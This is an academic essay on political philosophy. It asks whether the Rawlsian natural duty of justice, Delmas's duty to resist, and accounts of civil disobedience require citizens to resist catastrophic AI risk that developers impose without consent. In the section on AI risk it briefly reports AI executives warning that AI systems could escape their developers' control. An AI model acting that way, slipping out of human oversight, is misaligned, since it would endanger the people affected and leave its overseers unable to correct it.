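# The natural duty of justice and the duty to resist AI risk imposed without consent

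## The duty of justice and the question about AI risk

The natural duty of justice is a moral duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they are missing. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971). He held that the duty applies to everyone, regardless of what they have promised or which institutions they have joined. Later philosophers have argued that the same duty can require people to resist injustice, sometimes by breaking the law.

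It is an open question whether the natural duty of justice also calls for political action against the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some of the people who run the leading AI companies say publicly that the technology could endanger humanity, and the people who would share that danger do not appear to have agreed to it. No published work seems to make the full argument from the duty of justice to AI. Parts of it appear in theories of political obligation, the ethics of risk and writing on civil disobedience, but connecting them requires steps not found in any of that work.

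### Natural duties and obligations

Rawls divides the moral requirements on individuals into obligations and natural duties. People acquire obligations through voluntary acts, such as promising, marrying, taking a post, running for office or joining a game. The rules of a practice or institution determine what they must do, and they normally owe it to the particular people who cooperate in the same arrangement. Rawls derives all obligations from a principle of fairness, which requires a person to do her part in an institution if it is just and she has willingly accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

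Natural duties need no such act. Nobody can excuse cruelty by saying he never promised to be kind. People owe these duties to one another as equal moral persons, even if they share no institution. The distinction matters in politics because Rawls thinks that citizens in general have no political obligation in the strict sense. Most were born into their state, and it is hard to name a voluntary act that would bind them to it. Their duties to its institutions are mainly natural duties.

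He offers examples of natural duties, with no claim that they all follow from one principle. In sections 19 and 51 of the book he names:

- the duty of mutual aid, which is to help someone in need or danger when the helper can do so without excessive risk or loss;
- the duty not to harm or injure another person;
- the duty not to cause unnecessary suffering;
- the duty of mutual respect, which includes a readiness to give reasons to people whose interests one's actions materially affect;
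- the duty of justice.

Rawls introduces the duty of mutual respect only in section 51. Mutual aid is a positive duty, a duty to do someone good, while the duties about harm and suffering are negative. Rawls finds it plausible that negative duties weigh more when the distinction is clear, though he puts little emphasis on it. He admits that he has no general rule for resolving conflicts between natural duties. Each is a duty other things equal, so a person must weigh it against the other relevant considerations before she knows what she must do.

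### The two parts of the duty of justice

The compliance part of the duty of justice requires people "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us" (section 19). The reform part requires them to "further just arrangements not yet established". Rawls extends the compliance part to institutions that are not fully just but are as just as one can reasonably expect in the circumstances. A. John Simmons objected that the words "apply to us" leave unclear whom an institution binds, and Waldron (1993) tried to answer him in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*.

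Only the reform part of the duty has a cost limit, and Rawls words it in two ways. In section 19, people must further just arrangements when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". In section 51, the phrase is "with little cost to ourselves". These limits differ, since a year of unpaid evenings might not be too much to give to a cause on which many lives depend, but few people would call it little. Rawls does not comment on the change. He also puts "at least" before the condition in both places, so neither sentence strictly rules out a duty at higher cost. He is firmer elsewhere in section 19, where he says that people have a natural duty to bring about a great good if they can do so fairly easily, but that considerable cost releases them from it. Acts of heroism and self-sacrifice beyond that point are supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required.

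Rawls argues for the duty from the "original position", an imagined meeting at which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They choose duties after they have chosen principles that guarantee equal liberties, so he argues that making compliance depend on consent would give them no further protection. It would also do harm, because citizens would keep wondering whether their neighbours thought themselves bound, and the state might have to rely more on force. This reasoning concerns institutions that already exist. For the reform part of the duty, Rawls comes closest to giving a reason when he makes a point about coherence. A voter whose society has adopted principles of justice should back the party or law that fits them best, and if she judged her own conduct by a different standard, such as maximising total welfare, the two would conflict.

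In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini divides the reform part of the duty into reforming unjust institutions and building new ones where none exist or the existing ones are too weak. She writes about poverty and the distribution of resources, and does not apply this division to AI. If it were applied to AI, strengthening a national regulator would count as reform, and creating an international inspection body would count as building.

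### Imposing a risk

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm by one's own action. A driver, for example, imposes a risk on pedestrians. The danger from an asteroid is not risk imposition, because nobody's action causes it.

Standard risk analysis leaves out that difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that "risk" in its usual technical sense is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity, often the number of deaths. The entry compares a person who throws a brick from a high building at somebody below with one who throws it without checking whether anybody is there. A calculation of probabilities does not obviously express the moral difference between them. The entry argues that an ethics of risk also has to distinguish between risks that people take voluntarily, imposed risks that they accept, and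 imposed risks that they do not accept.

A risk can wrong someone even when no injury follows. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. The act still appears to violate the sleeper's rights, since no amount of pleasure could justify it and a bystander could permissibly have used force to prevent it. Stephen Perry argues that imposing a risk of physical harm is not itself a form of harm. If he is right, the duty not to harm does not by itself explain what the man did wrong, and a separate right against being put at risk has to explain it.

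Such a right is hard to state. Making toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour, yet no neighbour has a right that we go without toast. A natural repair is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, but Smith raises two difficulties. First, suppose the man picks his revolver at random from a hundred thousand, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of death is now minute, but the act still looks like a violation. Second, a risk can be spread over many people. Suppose a landowner can dump a poison in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his single neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold between those two figures would forbid using the pond and permit using the river, even though dumping the poison in the river will probably harm somebody.

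The river is an imperfect model for a technology that puts everybody at a small risk, because the arithmetic assumes that each person downstream runs an independent risk. If a catastrophe killed everyone together, the chance that anybody dies would be the same as each person's chance of dying, while the expected number of deaths would be the same as if the risks were independent.

The philosopher David McCarthy avoids thresholds by saying that every imposed risk infringes a right, and that good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. Smith objects that this weakens rights too much, since wanting toast would be enough to outweigh one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes a position close to McCarthy's, proposing a right not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others, which other considerations can override. It then looks for the exceptions in fair exchange.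 One person may put another at risk by driving, for example, because the other may drive too and both gain from the system as a whole.

### Three dangers with equal stakes

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control on the scale of whole populations. On 23 September 2026, the heads of two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general AI systems) spoke about this risk to the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons and that AI systems could advance beyond their developers' ability to control them (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). He also said that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could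 be a risk*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He added that the industry must not accept too much risk merely because the benefits seem too great to slow down (Mint, 2026, *AI at UNGA 2026*). Such warnings are weak evidence of how large the danger is, but they make it hard for either company to claim later that it did not foresee it.

We can test whether the human origin of a danger changes what a bystander owes by comparing dangers that are otherwise equal. Imagine a country of ten million people that faces an asteroid, a natural pandemic and a dangerous AI system. Each gives every inhabitant the same one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, with the same spread of possible death tolls. The pandemic virus crossed from animals rather than leaking from a laboratory, so nobody's action caused the danger. One citizen works for no AI company and holds no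 public office, so she has acquired no special obligations in the matter. By giving up an evening a week for a year, she can lower everybody's chance of death by one in ten million, whichever danger she works on, which saves one life in expectation. The figures are invented, and real asteroids, viruses and AI systems differ in all these respects.

The three cases are identical in the technical sense of risk. If the citizen owes more in the third, the reason cannot be the number of lives, the odds, her effectiveness or the burden on her. It must be that somebody is creating the danger and could stop. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made this point about competition between AI companies at the same Security Council meeting. According to Yeni Şafak, he said the race results from the companies' own choices and is "not a law of nature".

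She might owe more for AI than for the asteroid. For example, she might have to give up two evenings for AI but only one for the asteroid, or have to choose AI if she can work on only one of the three. Or she might owe something different. AI might require different acts, such as confronting a company, whereas the asteroid calls for telescopes, or the people at risk might have a right to demand that she act.

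Rawls's list leaves few possible sources for such a difference. Mutual aid applies equally to all three dangers, because the same people are in jeopardy and helping would be equally burdensome for her. In the AI case, the duty not to harm and the duty to give reasons fall on the developer, not on her. Any extra demand on her would most naturally come from the reform part of the duty of justice, on the ground that just institutions would not let one group put everyone else at such risk.

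Valentini holds that, when the stakes are equal, duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence, her other name for mutual aid, and that the person who benefits from a duty of justice can demand its performance. This seems to favour a stronger duty to resist AI risk. In her example, if Jenny runs a food-delivery company on which a disabled customer depends, she owes him the meals he has paid for. If she merely meets a hungry man abroad, she ought to feed him, but he cannot demand it. The example does not transfer smoothly to AI, because the developer, or the state that should control it, is in Jenny's position towards her customer, while the citizen is a third party. The Russian roulette case leaves a similar gap, since it shows that a bystander may stop the man with the revolver but not whether she must.

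There are three main answers to what citizens owe. The first is that they must resist AI risk, because imposing it without consent is an injustice. This answer builds on Candice Delmas's argument that the duty of justice can require citizens to resist. The second is that AI risk is a policy dispute and not an injustice, so citizens may campaign on it or leave it alone, as with other contested policies. Rawls gives this answer some support, since he restricts civil disobedience to cases of clear and substantial injustice. The third is that an asteroid or a pandemic creates the same duties as an AI system, since people can lack just institutions to protect them from natural hazards as well as from companies.

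## The argument that citizens must resist AI risk

Delmas (2018) argues in *A Duty to Resist* that the principles philosophers use to defend a duty to obey the law also require people to resist injustice, sometimes by breaking the law. Her cases include racial segregation, the treatment of undocumented migrants and the Saudi ban on women driving. The argument that citizens must resist AI risk is a reconstruction that extends her claim to AI.

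### From obeying the law to resisting injustice

Philosophers who defend a duty to obey the law usually allow citizens to disobey when an injustice is serious enough. Delmas thinks these philosophers should go further, and she begins with the Freedom Riders. In 1961, these activists rode integrated buses into the American South, where local authorities were ignoring a Supreme Court ruling against segregation on interstate travel. Mobs firebombed one bus and beat the riders, one of whom needed fifty-three stitches for his head wounds. By the end of the summer, Mississippi had imprisoned more than three hundred activists. When a journalist asked one of the white riders why he felt it was his responsibility to take part, he answered that it was every American's responsibility. On the usual view he was wrong, because the riders had a right to do what they did but no duty to show such courage.

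Delmas sides with the rider. The clearest account of her reasoning comes from Lai (2019), in a review of *A Duty to Resist*. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Some moral principle explains why people ought to obey the law in a just state.
2. That principle is about something other than obedience, such as supporting just institutions or rescuing people from danger. Obeying the law is one way to act on it.
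3. Where laws are unjust, obeying them can work against the principle, and resisting them can serve it better.
4. So anyone who accepts the principle as a reason to obey just laws should also accept it as a reason to resist unjust ones.

Delmas counts any act, legal or illegal, as resistance if it opposes unjust institutions and norms or refuses to conform to them, so a petition or a boycott can qualify. Resistance can also target private bodies such as corporations, which matters for AI because companies build the most capable systems.

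She describes the duty to resist as general and imperfect, so people may choose when and how to act on it. Other moral considerations can outweigh it, and it does not demand heroic self-sacrifice. But it does forbid inaction insofar as inaction supports the injustice.

### The four grounds

Delmas applies this reasoning to four principles, and they bind different people.

The natural duty of justice binds everyone. The part of it that concerns reform already requires people to help create just institutions, so Delmas mainly adds an account of when the duty calls for resistance. The review of *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the failures she thinks call for it, including wrongs to immigrants and other non-members, official misconduct, and governments keeping the public ignorant of important matters or shutting an issue out of political debate. One of her examples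 is Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

The principle of fairness binds people who take part in a cooperative scheme and benefit from it. If the scheme is just, they owe the other participants their share of the work, which includes following the rules. If it harms or exploits people, they ought to stop complying and stop benefiting. The same review gives Delmas's reasons for not simply telling them to leave. Leaving may be too great a burden, the victims may need some beneficiaries to stay and change the system from within, and returning past gains may be too complicated. In such cases she thinks beneficiaries should work for radical reform. She returns here to the white Freedom Rider, who had gained from segregation whether or not he ever supported it.

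The Samaritan duty is close to Rawls's duty of mutual aid and binds anyone in a position to help. The philosopher Christopher Wellman uses it to explain why citizens should obey the law. He argues that the state rescues everyone from the dangers of a lawless world, and that each citizen does her share of the rescue by obeying. But the law can also create danger or forbid people to help. Those who hid runaway slaves broke the law to rescue them, and people who shelter undocumented migrants today may do the same.

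Political association requires members of a political community to respect one another's dignity, an idea Delmas takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In a decent society, obeying common laws is one way to show that respect. When the law treats some members as inferior, the others owe them solidarity, and the victims may have to stand up for their own dignity. Lai points out that this can hold even when protest has no hope of changing the law, and a hunger strike may then be fitting.

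The Notre Dame review questions whether victims of injustice have a duty to resist it. They are not to blame for the injustice, and they often suffer most of the harm when a struggle fails, so resistance seems more like a right they may exercise when they judge the time is right. A duty is easier to justify for beneficiaries. The division between victims and beneficiaries does not fit catastrophic AI risk, because everyone is exposed to it, including the engineers who build the systems. A citizen may be entitled to accept the risk to herself, so if she has a duty to resist, she must owe it to the other people at risk, such as young children, who cannot act for themselves.

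### Whether theories of obedience support resistance

The main objection to Delmas is that a theory of why people should obey the law does not contain a duty to resist injustice. Sevel (2022), in a review of *A Duty to Resist*, complains that Delmas never makes the connection clear. She variously writes that both duties rest on the same grounds, that duties to resist are a core part of political obligation, and that they are a "friendly extension" of existing theories. If she means that all four theories entail a duty to resist, sometimes by violence, that would be a remarkable result and need much more explanation, but she may mean only the far weaker claim that someone who believes in a duty to obey the law can consistently accept a duty to resist.

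The best reply, which Lai's reading suggests, is that obedience is only a means of supporting just institutions. Someone who obeys the law for that reason has a reason to resist when obedience supports unjust institutions. Similarly, a nurse who follows a care plan for the patient's sake has a reason to challenge the plan when it harms the patient.

This reply works well for the natural duty of justice, since Rawls included a duty to reform from the start. It also works for the Samaritan duty, which was a duty to rescue people before anyone used it to explain obedience. It works less well for fairness, because a rule that people should do their share in a just scheme does not imply that they should fight an unjust one. It may imply only that they owe the unjust scheme nothing. To reach a duty of reform, Delmas needs a further principle, such as that people should not profit from wrongs done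 to others. That principle is plausible, but a theory of obedience can do without it. The reply partly works for political association. Mutual respect plausibly requires members to object when the law degrades one of them, but it does not settle how much more they must do.

Lafont (2023), in *Getting the duty to resist right*, objects from the opposite direction. She thinks the violation of fundamental rights alone justifies a duty to resist gravely unjust laws. Fairness, the Samaritan duty and associative obligations are weaker principles, and she argues that relying on them distorts our understanding of what victims are owed and by whom. If Lafont is right, adding more grounds can't strengthen the case for a duty to resist AI risk. The case depends on whether imposing the risk violates a fundamental right, such as the right against being put at risk, which Smith finds hard to formulate.

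More recent work has closely examined the methods of resistance. *The Ethics of Uncivil Protest and Resistance*, a 2025 collection with an introduction by Candice Delmas and Avia Pasternak, includes chapters on what makes protest uncivil and on uncivil activism and democratic legitimacy.

### Injustice that people do not recognise

People cannot knowingly resist an injustice they fail to see. Delmas draws on Iris Marion Young and Tommie Shelby to explain why people might miss one.

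Young's idea of structural injustice covers wrongs that no single person intends. As Delmas quotes her, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop their abilities, while giving other people power and opportunity. Delmas contrasts it with agent injustice, in which individuals directly and deliberately harm others.

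AI risk does not clearly fit under either heading. Developers knowingly take the risk, but they do not aim at a catastrophe, and on Perry's view a risk is not yet a harm. Competition between companies looks more structural, since each company may take risks that it would avoid if its rivals avoided them too. But Young's definition requires some people to gain while others lose, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would benefit no one. Her definition fits better if the danger is that AI gives a few companies or governments lasting power over everybody else.

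Delmas adopts Shelby's definition of an ideology as a set of widely held beliefs that misrepresent society and thereby help to create or preserve unjust relations. Such beliefs can make an injustice look inevitable. The belief that nobody can slow AI development may be an example, and Bengio rejected something like it at the Security Council. However, a belief is ideological in Shelby's sense only if it misrepresents the facts, so anyone who calls this one ideological still has to show that companies could slow down.

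The difficulty is greater when a society's own moral principles seem to approve of the injustice. Lim's *Clarifying Our Duties to Resist* illustrates this with Susan B. Anthony, who voted illegally with fourteen other women in Rochester, New York, in 1872. Anthony argued that women had the right to vote because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to abridge the privileges of citizens. She may seem to have been holding Americans to a principle of equality that they already accepted.

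Lim argues that this misreads the history. The courts agreed that women were equal citizens, but they took equality to cover matters such as inheriting property and suing in court, not voting. Public opinion largely supported them. In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Fourteenth Amendment did not give women the vote. The accepted conception of equality therefore could not be the basis for a duty to resist. If Anthony had such a duty, it came from the broader conception she was proposing, and she also had to persuade others to adopt it. This does not make justice relative to public opinion, since Lim allows that most people may have been wrong.

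Lim's modern example is a married couple who cannot settle in the wife's country because the husband's job and pay earn him too few points under its immigration system. Many people feel sorry for such couples without thinking the system is unjust. People may see AI risk similarly, as a worrying side effect of lawful business. A campaigner could reply that society already condemns people who endanger others without their consent, and that AI companies are endangering people in this way on a huge scale. If the public accepts that principle and agrees it covers AI, the campaigner can ask people to live up to their own standards. But perhaps people actually believe that companies may release a new technology until somebody proves it harmful. In that case, the campaigner first has to persuade them to accept a stricter principle.

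### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI, Delmas's reasoning gives the following argument:

1. Frontier developers expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe without their consent.
2. Exposing people to such a risk without their consent is a serious injustice.
3. Existing institutions permit it.
4. Citizens can help to end it at acceptable cost.
5. When institutions permit a serious injustice, people who can help to end it at acceptable cost have a duty to do so.
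6. Therefore, citizens have a duty to help end the imposition of AI risk.

Premise 1 combines a forecast with a claim about consent, and people dispute both. Mistakes about either could do serious harm. Lai notes that Delmas worries about people who are certain but wrong about injustice, such as opponents of abortion who murder abortion providers. Delmas recommends vigilance against propaganda and self-deception, and openness to being changed by moral dialogue. These virtues would help someone judge a forecast about AI, but they are not enough to determine how likely a catastrophe is.

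Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Driving also puts people at risk without asking each of them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts this as permissible because it is a fair exchange. A defender of premise 2 could say that AI development offers no such exchange, because hardly anyone can impose a comparable risk on the developers in return. A developer could answer that everyone stands to gain from new medicines and cheaper goods. The lack of consent alone cannot settle this disagreement, which also depends on how large the risk is, who gets the benefits and whether people could have had them more safely.

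Premise 3 turns a private wrong into a political one. A man who plays Russian roulette on strangers acts unjustly, but other citizens have no need to organise against him unless the law lets him carry on. A state can permit a risk by passing a law that allows it, failing to enforce a law against it, or having no law on the subject. Delmas counts a law as unjust when it violates principles such as due process and equal respect. A law that let a few people risk everyone's lives might be unjust by this standard even if nobody had yet been harmed.

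Premise 4 requires that citizens can make a difference and that the burden on them is not too great. Lim assumes both conditions when discussing resistance in general, so a defender of the AI argument cannot use that discussion to support them. On the second condition, Lai reports Delmas's reply that the duty to obey can already require people to pay taxes and risk their lives as conscripts, so the same grounds might also require a good deal of resisters.

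The four grounds rely on different premises:

| Ground | What it needs | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Natural duty of justice | Premises 1 to 4 | Everyone |
| Fairness | Premises 1, 2 and 4, and the claim that a person takes part in AI development or profits from it | Employees, investors and perhaps customers |
| Samaritan duty | Premise 4, and the claim that people are in grave danger | Anyone who can help |
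| Political association | Premises 1 to 4, and the claim that permitting the risk denies members equal respect | Members of the same state |

Fairness gives an engineer at an AI company, and perhaps a customer who pays for its products, a reason to act. It gives none to a farmer who has never used AI and gains nothing from it, though he faces the same danger.

Appeals to political association face a different problem, because it is hard to say which members the state treats as inferior if an AI catastrophe would kill ministers and executives along with everyone else. One reply is that the inequality lies in who decides, since a few people choose a risk that everyone must bear. Even so, political association grounds duties only between fellow members of a state. A Kenyan whom an American company puts at risk is not a fellow citizen of the Americans who could vote to restrain it. The natural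 duty of justice avoids both limits, because it applies to people with no connection to the industry and covers wrongs to foreigners.

### Which grounds could make AI special

The Samaritan duty does not depend on premise 2 or premise 3, so it applies to any danger, whatever the cause. A citizen choosing between the asteroid, the pandemic and the AI system has an equally strong Samaritan duty in all three cases.

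The Samaritan duty might even favour work on the asteroid over work on AI risk. According to the Notre Dame review, the duty concerns people in evident danger. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path once they have observed it long enough, but experts disagree widely about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

The cause of a danger can still affect what a rescuer has to do. An asteroid has no owner to oppose its deflection, but a company may have a legal right to continue its work, so protecting people from AI could involve opposing the company or breaking a law. This affects how people must carry out the rescue, but it doesn't make their duty to rescue any stronger.

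Only the natural duty of justice, fairness and political association could therefore distinguish AI risk from natural risks such as asteroids, and all three depend on premise 2, that imposing AI risk is unjust. If it is not unjust, citizens have only a Samaritan duty, which applies just as much to asteroids. Even if it is unjust, AI risk may not differ from asteroid risk in this way, since a lack of just institutions to protect people from natural hazards might also be an injustice.

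Premise 5 is also stronger than anything Delmas claims. She gives people discretion over how and when to resist, and her long list of injustices includes mass incarceration, racism, sexual violence, and unjust trade and energy policies. A woman who already spends her free evenings helping prisoners is resisting injustice, and Delmas's imperfect duty does not obviously require her to switch to AI. To show that she must, a defender of the argument would have to claim that some dangers are so grave that people may not leave them to others.

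### From a right to disobey to a duty

The British philosopher Rupert Read makes a similar claim about climate change. When he was helping to launch Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that uses non-violent civil disobedience, Read (2018) wrote that parents must rebel against an existential threat to their children's future, whatever the law says. On this view, the threat is so grave that parents have a duty to disobey, not just a right.

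In *Emergency action*, written in 2024, Read still defends a duty to act but no longer a general duty to break the law. He regards the right to civil disobedience over climate change as settled. He argues that everyone must do something about the threat, because it endangers whatever they care about, whether that is the arts, disability rights or their own children. He does not think people are excused because governments have failed, or because they feel powerless or suspect that it is too late. But each person's duty is to take the most effective action open to her, and for many people this will be lawful.

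Read thinks that disruptive climate protest in Britain had become counterproductive by 2024. He cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which only 17 per cent of adults, and 21 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, had a positive view of the protest group Just Stop Oil. Unpopular protesters can still change policy, so the poll is weak evidence that their methods fail. It better supports his claim that joining the group is an odd way to show solidarity with young people, since most of them do not support it.

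Read's later position is more convincing than his earlier one. A right to do something normally leaves a person free not to do it, and higher stakes do not remove that freedom on their own. Suppose a fire has trapped a child in a house. A passer-by may break a window to reach her if he has to. He has a duty to break it only if he has a duty to rescue her and no better way in, such as an open door. Similarly, a threat to everyone's survival can create a duty to act and a right to break the law without creating a duty to break it. For that, we would also need good reason to think that lawful action would achieve less and that the burden on the person breaking the law would not be too great.

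Delmas lets people choose among ways of resisting, but Read is stricter on this point and asks each person to do whatever would be most effective, given her talents and resources. He tells readers that they will probably have to change their lives, perhaps by giving away a fortune or leaving a job. That is well beyond the "little cost" that Rawls mentions. On Read's view, the woman who helps prisoners would have to consider the existential threat before her other projects, despite the good she already does.

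His reason for this priority does not depend on injustice, since an asteroid that destroyed civilisation would also destroy the arts and kill people's children. Read describes climate change as a threat that people have collectively imposed, but his argument from what people care about would work without that description. If the argument shows that citizens must act on AI risk, it also shows that they must act on an equally grave threat from an asteroid.

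Some calls for action on AI appeal to the scale of the possible harm. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth* (2022) called for a movement like Extinction Rebellion to oppose superintelligence, which it said could harm every living creature. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, compares AI with a meteor that has a 10 per cent chance of destroying all life. It argues that governments would cooperate to deal with the meteor, so campaigners may need to go beyond petitions if the threat from AI grows. The comparison gives a reason to take AI as seriously as a meteor, but no reason to think that citizens owe more in the case of AI.

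Read does not extend his own argument to superintelligence. In *What is to be done*, he says it is very doubtful that anyone will create it. But he expects AI to make other threats worse, including accidental nuclear war and dangerous synthetic biology, so he could still accept a duty to act on AI because of those threats.

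## The argument that AI risk is a policy dispute, not an injustice

The duty of justice can also count against resistance. Suppose a legislature holds hearings on a bill to require a licence for training the most capable AI systems, then votes it down. A citizen who followed the hearings thinks the vote was reckless. She may campaign, publish her reasons and vote against the members who opposed the bill. But on one reading of Rawls, the compliance part of the duty requires her not to break the law to stop the companies, because a just constitution allows legislatures to make such mistakes. Applying that reading to AI is a reconstruction, since the philosophers who developed it wrote about taxes, civil rights and nuclear weapons.

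### Why people should obey some unjust laws

In section 53 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks why anyone should comply with a law she believes is unjust. He notes that no method of making laws always produces just ones. People who agree on a just constitution still disagree about particular laws and need a way to decide. Majority rule is the best one available, although majorities sometimes err through ignorance or self-interest. If people obeyed only the laws they judged to be just, a vote would settle nothing. Someone who supports a just constitution must therefore accept being bound by some unjust laws, as long as they are not too unjust.

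Rawls sets two limits on the duty to obey. First, the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups over time, so the duty becomes doubtful for a minority that has suffered for many years. Second, nobody has to accept the denial of basic liberties, whether her own or other people's. Within these limits, he adds a "duty of civility" not to treat the faults of institutions as too ready an excuse for breaking their rules. Simmons (2010) explains in *Disobedience and Its Objects* that the two duties together require people to comply with the laws that apply to them in a nearly just society. This requirement covers only conduct, so the citizen in the example need not believe that the majority was right and can keep calling the vote reckless.

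AI risk seems to fall within the limit on unequal burdens, since everyone shares the danger. The fit is imperfect, because children bear the danger but cannot vote, and developers stand to gain much more than most people if all goes well.

The limit on basic liberties is harder to apply. Rawls counts protection from physical assault as part of the freedom of the person, and a critic could say that a company gambling with people's lives violates that freedom. A defender of the legislature would answer that a chance of an accident is not an assault, because otherwise approving an airport would violate the liberty of everyone under the flight path.

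Even if AI risk falls within both limits, the argument shows only that people should obey a law that may be unjust. It does not show that AI risk is a policy dispute rather than an injustice. The citizen would still have a duty to work lawfully for a better law, at a modest burden to herself. To free her from that duty as well, one would have to show that the vote was unwise but not unjust.

### Why the injustice must be clear

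Rawls's account of civil disobedience comes closer to treating AI risk as a policy dispute. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, a reprint from the same book, defines civil disobedience as public, non-violent, conscientious law-breaking that usually aims to change a law or policy. Rawls considers it only in a nearly just democracy, among citizens who accept the constitution. They break the law to appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and show their sincerity by acting openly and accepting the legal penalty.

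Rawls gives three conditions that normally justify such an act. The injustice should be substantial and clear. Lawful appeals to the majority should have failed. And groups with equally good complaints should not all break the law at once if the disorder would damage a just constitution. He calls these conditions presumptions and allows exceptions. For example, if the legislature has banned the religion of a weak minority, that minority need not try every lawful remedy first.

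Violations of equal liberty usually meet the clarity condition. When a law bars a minority from voting or owning property, people can see the wrong without studying the law's effects. Violations of the "difference principle", which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, are harder to recognise. Judging a tax law by that principle requires economic theory, statistics and, in Rawls's words, "shrewd judgment and plain hunch", so reasonable people reach different answers. A protester may struggle to keep self-interest out of her judgement, and will struggle even more to convince others that she has. Rawls therefore thinks people should normally leave tax policy to the political process, provided equal liberties are secure.

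A law on AI training looks much more like a tax law than a ban on voting. A statute that lets companies train models without a licence names no victims. A citizen can find a wrong in it only by judging how future systems will behave, whether developers will notice problems in time, and whether a foreign rival would build the same system anyway. Interests can distort these judgements on every side. Developers have money at stake, and a campaigner who has given years to the cause may find it hard to accept that the danger is smaller than she thought.

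### Whether a disputed probability can be clear enough

A disputed risk can be a clear injustice if even the lowest credible estimate is unacceptable. Suppose experts disagree about whether a planned chemical plant has a 2 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody in a nearby city. They can still agree that the plant should not open, because even 2 per cent is far too high.

AI risk passes this test only if no credible estimate is close to zero. Campaigners can't fairly dismiss experts as incompetent merely for giving a low figure. Two people who agree on the chance of disaster may also disagree about the benefits, including how many lives new medicines would save.

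A campaigner could instead base her complaint on facts that are easier to check. Anyone can find out whether the law requires a safety test before a company trains a dangerous system, and whether a legislature has ever debated the matter. She needs a less precise forecast to complain that nobody authorised the risk than to complain that the risk is too high. She still needs some forecast, because people don't expect a vote on small risks.

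Rawls also relies on an assumption that may fail for AI. He is willing to leave less visible injustices to ordinary politics partly because he presumes that, where equal liberty is fully honoured, they "will not get out of hand". This is plausible for taxes, since voters can repeal a bad tax law, but an AI catastrophe might kill voters or leave them unable to reverse it.

In one case, Rawls even bases a duty on the likelihood of injustice. He says that a man called up for military service may have a duty to refuse if the aims of the war are dubious enough and he is likely enough to receive flagrantly unjust orders. The conscript, like the AI campaigner, has to act on an estimate. But he is refusing to commit a wrong himself, so he is more like an engineer at an AI company than a citizen who wants to stop other people's work.

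The clarity condition may have little to do with whether something is unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* says Rawls imposes it because civil disobedience is more likely to succeed when everyone can recognise the wrong. On that explanation, clarity helps predict when law-breaking will persuade a majority, but a grave injustice can exist long before most people see it. The entry adds that some movements, including abolitionism, may have tried to change common morality rather than appeal to it. Susan B. Anthony did the same, if Lim is right about her. An earlier edition of the entry criticises Rawls for also leaving out legitimate values that do not wholly reduce to justice, such as security.

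If AI risk fails the clarity condition, citizens have a reason to oppose it lawfully, but that does not mean they face only a policy dispute.

### The missile protests and Dworkin's three kinds of disobedience

The closest precedent is the campaign against nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In 1979, NATO decided to station new American missiles there unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary, and deployment began in 1983. Supporters expected the missiles to deter a Soviet attack, while opponents thought they made nuclear war more likely. Protesters blocked roads and entered military bases, including Greenham Common in England. Cervera Marzal's *Can We Disobey in Democracy* lists the deployment in West Germany among six events that each set off a wave of academic writing on civil disobedience.

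Ronald Dworkin discussed the protests in "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest", a paper he gave to a German Social Democratic Party conference in Bonn in 1983. He wanted a "working theory" of disobedience that people could share even if they disagreed about the missiles. They could use it to judge protesters by the kind of conviction they acted on, without first deciding whether the protesters were right. Such a theory would be valuable for AI, since sceptics and campaigners may never agree on the chance of catastrophe but still have to live under the same rules about protest.

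Dworkin distinguished three kinds of disobedience:

- **Integrity-based:** a person refuses to do what her conscience forbids. Before the American Civil War, for example, some northerners broke the law by refusing to hand over runaway slaves. An engineer who defied a legal order to help build a system she thought monstrous would be acting in the same way.
- **Justice-based:** a person breaks the law to end a policy that wrongs others, typically one by which a majority oppresses a minority. Black Americans who sat at whites-only lunch counters were protesting in this way.
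- **Policy-based:** a person breaks the law because she thinks a policy is foolish or dangerous for everyone, including the majority that supports it. Dworkin placed most protest against the missiles here.

He also distinguished persuasive from non-persuasive strategies. Protesters who use a persuasive strategy try to make the majority listen, in the hope that it will change its mind. Those who use a non-persuasive strategy try to make the policy so burdensome that the majority gives it up, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. For example, they might block traffic or take up police time.

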